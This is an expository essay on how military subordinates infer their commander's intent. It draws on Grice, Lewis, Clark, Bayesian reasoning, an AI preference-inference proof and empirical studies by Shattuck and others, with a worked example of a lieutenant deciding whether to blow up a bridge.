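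The ideal concept that Builder and colleagues wrote for Nimitz half a century later warns against night surface actions, but Spruance may have worked that out for himself. As with the concept they wrote for Guderian, hindsight makes it easy to spell out what was implicit at the time, and so to underestimate how much subordinates filled in.

Midway was also an unusually favourable case because few commanders know so much about the enemy's plans. Builder and colleagues chose their six battles partly out of personal interest and presented the study as a preliminary exploration. The study does not establish that a good enough concept makes communication during a battle unnecessary. The condition about doctrine, training and common knowledge is its more useful result. Their theory takes the rest of the pyramid for granted, but even a perfect explicit statement depends on it.

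### Does the theory stand up?

The most thorough criticism of Pigeau and McCann came from David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski, their colleagues at a Canadian defence research agency. It was published in a book for which Pigeau and McCann wrote the foreword. The three critics liked the theory and asked whether anyone could test it.

The layers overlap. Farrell's example of the hill comes from a paper on a 2004 planning experiment, in which officers from several countries formed a single headquarters over a computer network. After the first day it was clear that they expected different things of their commander. The Germans expected some high-level guidance, the British expected the commander to be closely involved in the planning, and the Americans were somewhere in between. These expectations probably come from both military training and national culture. Bryant and colleagues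 point out that armies develop within cultures, and that individuals and institutions in turn change those cultures, so it is hard to assign a belief to one layer. The distinction matters in practice because a few weeks of joint training might overcome a difference in doctrine but would probably do little about a difference in upbringing.

Bryant and colleagues also found no evidence for Pigeau and McCann's assumption that the cultural layer of expectations has the most influence and the personal layer the least. That assumption does not easily explain the quarrel between Guderian and Kleist, two generals who had the same nationality and had served in the same army for decades.

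Part of the trouble is that "influence" can mean ruling actions out or deciding between those that remain. Culture may rule out far more actions than personal experience does, while personal experience decides between the few that are left. At Harn, no officer in the battalion would consider using the families as a shield, but that expectation, however powerful, does not help B Company's commander choose between the second bridge and staying put. Knowing the battalion commander's attitude to risk might help with that choice.

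The most serious objection is that the theory could become circular, even though the two scientists behind it had set out to rid the field of circular definitions. Suppose one battalion coordinates its attack well and another does not. If the only evidence that the first had common intent is that its attack went well, then common intent cannot explain why the attack went well.

To avoid circular reasoning, Bryant and colleagues want researchers to define and measure common intent separately from the success it is supposed to produce. A researcher could separately ask the battalion commander and the company commanders what B Company should do if the bridge blew up. They could then check whether battalions whose answers agreed later performed better, and whether training that increased agreement also improved performance. Even a positive result would not show that common intent differs from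 a shared mental model. Bryant and colleagues see little difference between the two, except that mental models usually concern narrower tasks.

Farrell had already tried to measure common intent in the 2004 experiment, with mixed success. For one of his four measures, he asked staff members to rate how consistent other teams' actions were with their own and with the commander's intent. Consistent action is what common intent is meant to cause, so this measure is still circular. For a better measure, he gave the staff true-or-false questions about the commander's intent, prepared in consultation with the commander. A researcher can score these without knowing how the plan turned out. But Farrell's main conclusion was that common intent is a robust way to measure team effectiveness, which comes close to treating cause and effect as the same thing.

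The circularity problem is therefore solvable, and experimenters who compare what commanders want with what subordinates independently choose have largely avoided it. The objections about the layers still stand. By 2006, Pigeau and McCann had moved away from the pyramid to emphasize limits, reasoning and commitment, but they conceded they had no empirical justification for these either. No published study seems to have measured how much each layer contributes. A commander who takes over an unfamiliar unit can still use the pyramid as a list of places to look for differences, but has no good reason to start at the bottom.

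## Why can intent not be recovered from the orders alone?

Pigeau and McCann describe what people bring to an order, but assume that they have to bring something. A sceptic might say they only have to because orders are badly drafted, and that if commanders wrote down exactly what they wanted, subordinates could simply read it and nobody would need years of shared schooling.

### An order that fits two intentions

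Suppose a lieutenant's platoon is guarding a bridge. Engineers have rigged it with explosives and shown the lieutenant how to detonate them. At noon the company commander radios, "Hold the bridge until 1800", and soon afterwards the radio fails. At 1700 the enemy attacks in strength, and the lieutenant can see that the platoon will lose the bridge within minutes.

The commander may have wanted the bridge for the brigade's own crossing, which begins at 1800 (intention A). In that case, the lieutenant should leave the explosives alone, because the brigade might retake a captured bridge but can't drive across a demolished one. Or the commander may have wanted to keep enemy tanks on the far bank until new defences are ready at 1800, preferably without destroying the bridge (intention B). Under B, the lieutenant should blow up the bridge at once. The order fits both intentions, and for five hours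 the platoon could satisfy both by doing the same thing.

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations. For orders, the claim is that the words usually fit more than one intention, and that readers choose between them using background knowledge that isn't in the orders.

Subordinates often know what their commander wants, and the words of the order help them a great deal. A lieutenant who marched the platoon away at 1300 would have no excuse, but nobody could work out what to do at 1700 from those five words alone.

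### What listeners add to the words

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how people convey more than they literally say. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) called what a speaker conveys without saying it an "implicature". He thought that people in conversation normally assume they are cooperating, each contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He divided this into maxims, such as giving enough information, not saying what one believes to be false, being relevant and being clear.

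In one of his examples, a stranded driver says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or sells petrol. But the reply would be irrelevant otherwise, so the driver can work out that the passer-by thinks it is open, or at least that it may be. This depends on both of them knowing that garages sell petrol. An American who thinks of a garage as somewhere to park might be puzzled by the reply.

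According to Grice, to work out what a speaker implies, a listener needs the conventional meanings of the words and what they refer to, the assumption of cooperation, the context, and other background knowledge. The speaker and listener must both have all this, and know or assume that they do. A written order gives the lieutenant only a string of words, so everything on Grice's list, including what the words mean, has to come from elsewhere.

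The lieutenant can still infer something from the order. A cooperative commander wouldn't give a time for no reason, so something must happen at 1800 that relieves the platoon of its task. That inference seems sound, but the brigade's arrival and the completion of the defences would explain the time equally well.

Grice stated his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, and noted that the scheme would need widening to cover directing what others do, which includes giving orders. He compared conversation with helping someone mend a car. If the person mending it needs four screws, they expect the helper to hand over four, not two or six. A helper who has never repaired a car wouldn't know how many to hand over.

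Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Grice imagined a teacher writing a reference for a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The teacher must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Someone who had never seen a reference might take the letter for mild praise.

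A subordinate could read a short order in the same way, but speakers have many reasons to say too little. Grice's examples include a man who says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" because he doesn't know the town, and adults who talk obscurely because a child is in the room. A commander's order might be short because brigade headquarters hasn't yet decided what to do, because the enemy may be listening, or because the commander is busy or thinks the lieutenant already understands. The lieutenant needs some idea of which reason applies before concluding anything from the commander's silence about the explosives.

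### Knowing what the other person knows

Even the right background is of limited use to the lieutenant if the commander can't count on the lieutenant having it. The American philosopher David Lewis explained how people come to rely on each other in this way in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis defines a convention as a regularity that people follow in a recurring situation because they expect everyone else to follow it. They must also have roughly the same preferences, and there must be another regularity that they would have followed just as willingly if everyone else had, as people who drive on the right would have driven on the left. All of this has to be common knowledge among them.

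The simplest case is two friends who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to, as long as they both go to the same one. A commander and a lieutenant face much the same problem with the word "hold". They could take a bare "hold" to mean that the bridge should be preserved, so a commander who wanted it denied to the enemy would add "and destroy it if you must". Or they could take it to mean that the bridge should be denied to the enemy, so a commander who needed the bridge itself would add "intact". Either practice works if both people follow it, but neither can tell from the word alone which one is in force.

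Lewis's own example of a signal was military. In 1775 the American patriot Paul Revere arranged for lanterns in a Boston church to show how the British were coming, one if by land and two if by sea. Nobody could have understood the lanterns without knowing the arrangement. Armies reduce the risk of confusion by publishing definitions of verbs such as "seize" and "secure". This helps a good deal, but it does so by adding to the shared background, since the definitions are in a manual and the order works only if both the sender and the receiver have learned them.

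Lewis was also among the first to analyse common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but think nobody else does. If one of them announces it aloud, everybody knows that everybody knows, and so on. An order given to a room of officers looks like this kind of announcement.

But Lewis added the condition that people must know they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information", so that each can expect the others to draw the same conclusions from what they have all heard. If the officers don't know this about each other, they lack common knowledge of what the commander meant, even though they have common knowledge that the commander spoke.

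The American psychologist Herbert Clark makes it easier to see where the trouble arises. Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, adapted Lewis's account to explain what he calls common ground, the information that people take themselves to share. Some fact is common ground for a group if there is a basis for it that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone in the group has information that the basis holds.
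2. The basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information.
3. The basis indicates the fact in question to everyone.

Suppose the basis is the order to hold the bridge, given at a briefing. Everyone hears it and can see that the others have heard it, so it meets conditions 1 and 2. It fails condition 3 if it indicates A to one officer and B to another.

The failure may go unnoticed. Clark imagines walking on a beach with his son and finding a shell. He assumes they both take it for a snail shell, while his son assumes they both take it for a conch. Clark discovers the mistake only when he later mentions the snail shell and his son asks, "What snail shell?" People act on their own beliefs about what they share, so two people can each be confident that they have common ground when they have none.

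Clark (2025), in the summary *Common Ground*, distinguishes two sources of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group, such as paediatricians or Californians, and lets people rely on a great deal of shared knowledge as soon as they learn they are both members. Personal common ground comes from experiences people have had together. An infantry officer can assume that any other infantry officer knows what a counter-attack is, but only someone who has served with a particular company commander is likely to know what "hold" means when that commander is in a hurry.

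Membership is fully useful only when both people share it. Clark notes that an outsider who meets an eye doctor can guess the kinds of things she knows, such as the diseases of the eye, but knows few of the particulars. Similarly, a lieutenant attached from another army knows that the host army has views on when to demolish bridges, but not what they are.

Many philosophers think Lewis asked for too much. If common knowledge requires people to hold every level of "I know that you know that I know", the number of beliefs quickly becomes absurd. Clark calculates that stopping at the fourth level still produces 30 beliefs for two people and more than 11,000 for ten. On the same formula, a platoon of thirty would need over 800,000. Clark answers that people don't store these beliefs and only keep track of the basis for them. Others, including the economist Ken Binmore, have attacked the requirement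 of common knowledge itself. The argument about orders holds either way, because it assumes only that sender and receiver must share some background and be fairly confident that they do. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, go further and hold that people can't even begin to coordinate on what they are talking about without a vast amount of shared background.

### The arithmetic of a bare order

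Bayes' rule shows how much a reader should learn from an order. The rule describes how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. For two possible intentions, it comes to this:

odds of A over B after the order = odds of A over B before it × (chance of this order under A ÷ chance of this order under B)

The order contains neither the odds before the order nor the ratio in brackets. The odds are the reader's expectations. The ratio describes the sender's habits by comparing how readily this commander would use these words when wanting A and when wanting B.

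First suppose that the commander would be equally likely to say "Hold the bridge until 1800" under either intention. The ratio is then 1, and the order does not change the reader's beliefs about which one he has. A lieutenant trained mainly for attacks, in which bridges are for crossing, may expect A with probability 0.9, while one who has spent a month covering retreats may expect it with probability 0.2. Although they hear the same order and both reason correctly, at 1700 the first lieutenant saves the bridge and the second destroys it.

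Suppose a lieutenant has no expectations either way, so that A and B each start at 0.5, and consider two commanders with different habits. The first usually spells out demolition. When this commander wants to deny a bridge to the enemy, nine orders in ten include an instruction to destroy it if necessary, and one in ten is bare. When the bridge is for crossing, nine in ten are bare. The second commander assumes demolition is understood and is careful to say "intact" when the bridge is for crossing, so the proportions of bare orders are reversed.

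| Who is involved | Belief in A before | Chance of the bare order under A | Chance of the bare order under B | Belief in A after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant trained for attacks | 0.9 | equal | equal | 0.9 |
| Lieutenant used to retreats | 0.2 | equal | equal | 0.2 |
| Undecided lieutenant, commander who spells out demolition | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Undecided lieutenant, commander who spells out preservation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

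For the commander who spells out demolition, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Belief in A is therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 0.9. With the other commander it is 0.1. The same silence about the explosives is good evidence for A from one commander and for B from the other. A lieutenant who transfers between their companies without knowing that they differ will be confident but wrong most of the time.

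The lieutenant also has to weigh the consequences, which may matter more than the probabilities. A lieutenant who gives A a probability of 0.2 should still leave the bridge standing if wrongly destroying it would be more than four times as bad as wrongly letting the enemy have it. How bad each mistake would be depends on what the commander values, which isn't in the order either.

Clearer wording can overcome a difference in expectations. Suppose the commander says "Hold the bridge intact until 1800", and everyone agrees that commanders are 99 times as likely to say this under A as under B. Belief in A rises to above 0.99 for the lieutenant trained for attacks, and from 0.2 to about 0.96 for the one used to retreats. The extra word "intact" nearly settles the matter because both lieutenants already knew how commanders use it, and agreed about it.

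### Would a longer order help?

Commanders should certainly resolve the ambiguities they can foresee. A sceptic might reply that they can keep adding words until no ambiguity remains, since each addition takes little effort, but it is much less clear that they could ever finish.

Part of the difficulty is that any words added to an order also need interpreting. If the commander adds "destroy it rather than let the enemy take it", the lieutenant has to decide what counts as taking it. One enemy scout on the far end probably doesn't count. Perhaps the enemy has taken it once their machine guns cover the roadway, even if nobody has set foot on it. The commander could define "take", but the lieutenant would then have to interpret the definition.

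Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the classic example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes the expected numbers as far as 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008 and 1012, and thinks this is going on in the same way. The numbers up to 1000 fit both the teacher's rule and the pupil's. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil may misunderstand that explanation too. Wittgenstein thought that explanations come to an end in a trained practice, where people eventually just go on as they have learned, and he didn't conclude that rules are meaningless. Similarly, the two lieutenants behave identically from noon until 1700 and only then diverge.

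Logic has its own version of the regress, which goes back to Lewis Carroll. The philosopher W. V. Quine used it to argue against the idea that people could create logic just by agreeing on its rules. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, someone who stipulates that a rule of inference is valid has only added another statement, and needs a further rule to draw any consequences from it. An army that attached an annex on how to interpret its orders would have much the same problem, because officers would have to interpret the annex too.

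An order also takes a lot for granted, even when none of its words look ambiguous. In "Literal Meaning" (1978), the American philosopher John Searle imagines a customer who orders a hamburger, specifying how to cook it and what to put on it. The restaurant serves it encased in a large block of solid plastic that the customer would need a jackhammer to open. The restaurant hasn't carried out the order, although nothing in the order ruled out the plastic. If the customer ruled out plastic next time, the order would still leave other assumptions unstated, such as that the hamburger shouldn't be a mile wide.

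Searle later called what the customer relied on "the Background". He thought it consisted of abilities and habits, such as knowing how to eat in a restaurant, and couldn't be reduced to a list of beliefs. If he is right, a complete order is impossible in principle. Philosophers still argue about that, but it makes little difference to a commander, because even if a complete list were possible, it would take several lifetimes to write.

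The number of contingencies also grows quickly. Suppose the right action at the bridge depends on ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether civilians are on it, whether the river is fordable and whether the brigade is running late. Ten questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and twenty have more than a million. A good general rule can cover many of these combinations, which is the purpose of an intent statement, but somebody still has to judge how the rule applies to each. The range of questions may also have widened. Colonel Bernd Horn, in Stouffer and Farley's book, describes forces that might do humanitarian, peacekeeping and combat work in the same area on the same day. He concludes that they can no longer rely on orders tailored to particular tasks and situations.

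Commanders don't know in advance which of these questions will come up. Grice compares information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will use it. A listener may later ask questions the speaker never thought of.

Longer orders can even create new misunderstandings. Grice observed that listeners who receive more information than they need may look for a special point in the excess. If the commander lists six circumstances in which the lieutenant may blow up the bridge, the lieutenant may well conclude that a seventh is forbidden, though the commander may have stopped at six only for lack of time. A shorter order would have left the lieutenant freer to use common sense.

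Ordinary workplaces provide similar evidence. Pigeau and McCann explain that working to rule slows production because most businesses depend on staff to solve many small problems for which nobody has written rules, and perhaps nobody ever will. Their standard case of a workplace run by written procedure is the car assembly line, and one might expect a car manufacturer to be the employer most able to put everything into the rules.

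Working to rule is a useful natural experiment because the workers, their knowledge and the rules all stay the same, and only the workers' willingness to fill gaps in the rules changes. But some of the slowdown may come from obeying fussy rules that everybody usually ignores, in which case the rules require too much rather than leave gaps. Working to rule also shows only that the existing rules are incomplete, not that nobody could complete them.

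### A proof about behaviour

Researchers in artificial intelligence have met a similar problem when trying to build machines that infer what people want by watching them. Someone who sees a lieutenant blow up a bridge could conclude that the lieutenant wanted it gone and acted competently, or that the lieutenant wanted to save it and pressed the wrong switch. The observer has to assume something about how well people pursue what they want in order to infer what it is.

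In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a limit on inferring what a person wants from what they do. They represent what the person wants by a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. A "planner" p represents all the person's reasoning, including its mistakes, and turns the reward function into a policy π, which fixes what the person does in each situation. The observer sees only π and looks for a planner and a reward function that could have produced it, so that p(R) = π.

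They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour π whatever the reward is, so every reward fits. The probability of a behaviour given a reward is a sum over all possible planners, weighted by how likely each one is, so it cannot be calculated without an assumption about those weights. The bridge calculation had the same gap, because the order could not count as evidence for anything without knowledge of the commander's habits.

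The result applies fairly directly to orders. The policy is the orders a commander would give in each possible situation, and the planner is the commander's habits of turning wishes into words. For any complete record of those orders and any set of wishes, some habits would connect the two. For example, a commander who always spoke ironically would order "Hold the bridge" when wanting to lose it.

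People bring to an order the assumption that commanders normally mean roughly what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of starting point a "normative assumption". They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people routinely judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, though not always. They cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Officers in a coalition might likewise interpret each other's orders differently.

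The proof begins with an observer who assumes nothing, so it covers a harder problem than an army faces. An officer reading an order already speaks the language and knows a good deal about people. This background may leave two plausible readings of the intent, as at the bridge, or only one. The number depends on the facts of the case, and no theorem can determine it. The proof does show that even a very clever reader cannot recover intent without any background.

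### Charity, simplicity, more data and asking

A reader who assumes that the commander is sensible can rule out the ironic commander and the hamburger in plastic. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could interpret a speaker at all without it. But the reader still needs a view of what a sensible commander would want, and a sensible commander might want either A or B. Readers may also attribute their own judgement to the commander. Guderian and Kleist disagreed about how much risk to take after crossing the Meuse, and each presumably thought his own view was the sensible one.

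Preferring the simplest explanation of the orders helps less than it seems to. In the bridge example, the simplest reading may be the literal one, that the platoon should hold the bridge until six o'clock. This reading is predictable, and it is right for most of the afternoon. But once the platoon can't hold the bridge, the literal reading gives no guidance about the next best thing to do.

Simplicity fails more badly in the formal setting, where Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Some of the shortest descriptions are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. In another, the person wants each action for its own sake and has no further aim. In a third, the person hates every action and always chooses the one they hate most. All three fit the observed behaviour perfectly,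 and their programs are barely longer than one that describes the behaviour alone.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't distinguish their real wishes from the exact opposite. Anyone with a believable account of what a person wants and how they act on it can reverse both parts, so that someone who competently pursues a goal becomes someone who wants the opposite but perversely avoids it. The behaviour is identical, and the description is barely longer. This result assumes that the descriptions are written in a reasonable programming language, since somebody could always invent one in which the right answer is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the accounts people would accept are more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases are so varied and detailed, but this remains a conjecture.

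Further observation of the same kind adds nothing, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Other researchers have obtained better results by varying the environment and assuming more about the agent. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, whose earlier work Armstrong and Mindermann cite, showed that observing an agent across enough different environments can reveal its reward if the agent always acts optimally. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments can be enough if the agent's choices vary at random in a way the observer already knows. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later found that small errors in such assumptions can lead to large errors about what the agent wants.

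Similarly, five quiet hours at the bridge, or even five years of them, give the lieutenant no evidence about whether the commander wants A or B, because the platoon would have spent them in the same way under both. The lieutenant could learn from having seen earlier bridges nearly fall and having heard afterwards what the commander had wanted. Twenty such cases would give a decent estimate of the commander's habits, but the lieutenant would have to assume that the commander hadn't changed and that this bridge resembled the others in the ways that matter.

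Asking recovers far more than the other three, and usually takes less effort. If the lieutenant had asked at noon whether to blow up the bridge in an emergency, the commander could have answered in a few seconds. Clark calls this kind of exchange grounding and considers it a normal part of conversation. In a recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She isn't sure she heard him properly, so she repeats the words "have a car" as a question and answers only once he has confirmed them.

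Answering a question takes more words, so in principle the regress starts again. In practice, people stop when they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, which is all that Clark thinks grounding achieves. People who insist on more face the problem in a computer science puzzle, in which two generals must attack at the same time but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. One proposes an hour and the other confirms it, but the second general can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, so the first must confirm the confirmation. No number of messages gives both generals complete certainty, so at some point they have to attack without it.

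Asking also requires a working radio and somebody at the other end with time to talk. A bigger difficulty is that the lieutenant has to realise there is something to ask. The lieutenant used to retreats might well have wondered about the explosives, but the one trained for attacks, who expects brigades to cross bridges, may never have thought of B. Armies therefore use backbriefs, in which subordinates explain an order to the commander as they understand it. This can reveal a misreading that nobody has suspected. Even so, a lieutenant could repeat this order perfectly and describe where every machine gun will go without mentioning what the platoon will do if it loses the bridge early.

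## How often do subordinates read their commander's intent correctly?

In the mid-1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, let real units brief their plans back to their commanders, then asked them what they would do when the plan stopped working. This is still the most direct test of whether subordinates can work out what their orders leave unsaid, which even a perfect backbrief may not show. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes the method and the results, which were probably worse than most officers would have guessed.

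### Four battalions and 32 surprises

Shattuck studied four active-duty battalions (two tank, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry). Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counter-attack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with an intent statement. The four company commanders in each battalion took another week to write their own orders and brief them back. The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were just practising writing orders.

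An investigator then read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not carry out its task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. According to Shattuck and Woods, the intent statement contained enough information to guide the company commander in both cases.

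The battalion commanders explained what they would expect each company to do. The company commanders received the same reports and thought aloud on video while they decided. The battalion commanders then watched the videos and judged whether each response matched their intent. Some former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers.

Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses, or 53 percent. In three of these, the company commander stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misunderstood the information. In three others, the decision differed substantially from the one the battalion commander had described, but he accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34 percent of all episodes.

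Removing the three coincidences makes sense, because an officer who does the right thing for the wrong reason may well do the wrong thing next time. The other three are harder to judge. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist who reviewed eight studies of intent for Stouffer and Farley's book, points out that Shattuck asked whether a response matched the action the battalion commander had in mind. But a response can differ from that action and still fall within the commander's intent. At Harn, for example, the battalion commander might expect B Company to seize the second bridge, but be just as satisfied if it found a ford that the brigade's vehicles could cross.

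Keeping those three episodes gives 14 matches out of 32, or 44 percent, which is probably fairer than either published figure. Stewart suspects that some of the 15 responses the commanders rejected may also have been within their intent. Nobody asked the commanders about this, so there is no way to know how many.

### Why did so many company commanders miss?

The successful company commanders usually started by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognised that they would have to coordinate with their neighbours. The unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the intent statement, even though they had it and it applied to their situation. So at least some of the failures came from not using the statement, and a fuller one might not have prevented them.

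This doesn't prove that looking at the statement would have led them to better decisions, because careful officers may be more likely both to consult the order and to decide well. The people who judged that the statements contained enough information also knew which surprises were coming, so their judgment has the same hindsight problem as the command concepts of Builder and colleagues.

The 34 percent figure reflects tactical skill as well as understanding, because some of the failures had little to do with reading intent. One company commander decided to move his unit when there wasn't time, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank. A few commanders refused to act without more information, and others had information about the enemy but didn't take it into account.

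Some company commanders kept to their assigned task even when a major event nearby threatened the battalion's larger aim. David Woods, Shattuck's co-author, had already seen this kind of mistake in studies of nuclear power plants. Operators there sometimes kept following a procedure after the situation had changed, and sometimes improvised without the knowledge or guidance they needed. Telling people to use more initiative might reduce the first error but could easily increase the second.

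Shattuck also found that battalion and company commanders sometimes disagreed about what doctrinal terms such as "delay" meant. One officer might take it to mean slowing the enemy while falling back, and another, holding a position for as long as possible. Published definitions don't always prevent this, because an officer who is confident about a word has no reason to look it up or ask.

The intent statements were also flawed, because their sections on method were often very specific. Shattuck and Woods compare such a statement to a single path from the start of an operation to its end. If the commander foresaw an obstacle on the path, the subordinate can switch to a contingency plan. Otherwise a list of steps doesn't help, and the subordinate needs to know the range of outcomes the commander would accept. This supports the old American objection to putting method in the intent statement,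 or at least to the detailed kind that the Australians also try to exclude. It also qualifies the claim that the statements were sufficient, since a company commander may have had to find the purpose among instructions that no longer applied.

### Did knowing the commander help?

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer did better. This fits poorly with Pigeau and McCann's theory that implicit intent spreads as people spend time together, which implies that nearly two years in the same battalion should help.

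It isn't strong evidence against them, however. Sixteen officers are too few to reveal a modest effect, especially across four battalions whose commanders may have differed in how clearly they wrote. Months served together are also a crude measure, because a commander and subordinate may discuss vehicle maintenance every day and never discuss how much risk to take. And Shattuck chose situations that the written statement was supposed to cover, where familiarity would matter less. Stewart suggests comparing each battalion order with the response its commander expected, to see how much the subordinate had to supply from implicit intent. That would better test whether time together helps.

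The headline figure is also uncertain because the sample is small. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20 and 52 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because the episodes were not independent, as each company commander supplied two of them and each battalion commander judged eight.

Shattuck also didn't give the same reports to a comparison group, such as company commanders who had seen the tasks but not the intent statement, or officers from a different battalion. Without one, nobody can tell how much the statement contributed, or whether 34 percent is much better than a competent stranger would manage. The figure also applies only to unexpected situations. Company commanders presumably do what their commander wants much more often when the plan is working, because the order tells them what to do.

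### Does the wording of the intent statement matter?

In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) tested Shattuck's concern that statements of intent can be too specific. In a simulated law enforcement task, they compared a statement of the values subordinates should use to set priorities with one that prescribed the specific actions the commander preferred. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statement of values produced greater agreement between commander and subordinates.

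This is roughly what one would expect, since subordinates can use a value such as "save time, even at some risk" to rank options the commander never considered.

Winner and colleagues measured agreement by having people rank possible courses of action, then calculating how closely the rankings of commander and subordinate matched. The usual formula for a rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

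where n is the number of options and d is the difference between the two ranks given to an option. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Here is how it might work for B Company after the bridge at Harn blows up:

| Option | Battalion commander | Officer X | Officer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the bridge downstream | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Help A Company in the town | 2 | 1 | 2 |
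| Halt and wait for orders | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Chase the retreating platoon | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Correlation with the commander | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each officer has swapped two neighbouring options, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Ranking the options gives credit for near misses, which Shattuck's match-or-mismatch scoring did not. But the two officers get the same score even though officer Y would do what the commander wants and officer X would go to the town and leave the second bridge alone. A company carries out only one of its options at a time, so an officer can have a high correlation and still make a bad decision.

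In an Australian Army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy asked brigade commanders and their subordinates to rank four possible reactions to a short scenario. Stewart reports that for one scenario, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with each other but not with their superior. Murphy had too few participants for a formal analysis, but the case suggests that an officer's colleagues may confirm an interpretation that their commander doesn't share.

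The wording of an intent statement may also affect how well a team works together. Hayne, Troup and Li (2013), in *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, gave teams in a gaming environment one of two intent statements. They expected a goal expressed authoritatively to be more memorable and so help the team develop a shared mental model. Teams that received this version did significantly better on measures of team process. This does not show that they understood the intent better, because a team can cooperate smoothly on a mistaken reading of its orders.

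### True or false?

Farrell's true-or-false questions test understanding more directly. In the 2004 multinational planning experiment, staff members answered 24 of them and got about 70 percent right.

Guessing would produce a score of 50 percent. If people either knew an answer or guessed at random, a score of 70 percent would mean they knew only about two answers in five. This is a simplification, but it gives a better idea of the result than the raw score. The questions also seemed fairly straightforward, and the general view afterwards was that they did not test implicit intent enough, where people might do worse.

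Farrell's other measures were even harder to interpret. He had hoped observers could tell from discussion and body language whether the staff understood the commander. But the commander briefed them over a computer network with no discussion, and the staff stared at their screens. Organisers and players also had to keep correcting the planning process, and he couldn't tell whether this was a cause or a result of poor common intent.

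Andrew Leggatt analysed true-or-false answers from more than 100 people in the same experiment. According to Stewart, the groups closest to the commander in the organisation did better than the others, while physical location made no difference except in the non-English-speaking countries, where scores were lower. The groups close to the commander were better at rejecting false statements but no better at recognising true ones.

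Stewart suggests that it takes more implicit knowledge to know what a commander does not want, because orders concentrate on what he or she does want. An earlier study by the psychologist Gary Klein supports this view of orders, since only five of the 35 US Army intent statements he examined named an outcome to avoid. Leggatt's result is also some evidence that closeness to the commander helps, contrary to Shattuck's finding about time served. But the groups close to the commander may have just heard more of what he said.

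*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) used the same method in a peace-enforcement exercise that the United States and Singapore ran in 2006. One question was whether it would fit the commander's intent for the force to take media credit for recapturing a naval base (it would not). The exercise took place twice, with different staffs. The first staff had e-mail, text chat, shared files and face-to-face meetings. The second also had video conferences, internet calls, and shared maps and whiteboards, and the researchers expected it to do better.

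The second staff did much worse than the first. The researchers scored each person on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone can tell true statements from false ones. Guessing gives a score of zero. The first staff averaged 1.35 and the second 0.49, which correspond to about 75 and 60 percent correct for people with no general leaning towards "true" or "false".

The better tools did not necessarily cause the difference, because the staffs and their commanders also differed. About two-thirds of the first staff had previously served in peace or stability operations, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who answered the question in the second. The first commander also seemed to have a stronger presence, and he assigned one officer to make sure everybody understood his intent. Thomas and colleagues also treat understanding the intent and being aware of the situation as the same thing,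 so some of their questions may have tested whether people knew what was going on. The exercise does show that more ways to communicate did not guarantee better understanding.

### Do people know when they have misread it?

Confidence seems a poor guide to whether somebody has misunderstood. The second staff in the US-Singapore exercise was as confident in its answers as the first. In the 2004 experiment, participants from the non-English-speaking countries scored lower than everyone else but were just as confident. Confidence still has some value, since Leggatt found that the best-performing group was also the most confident.

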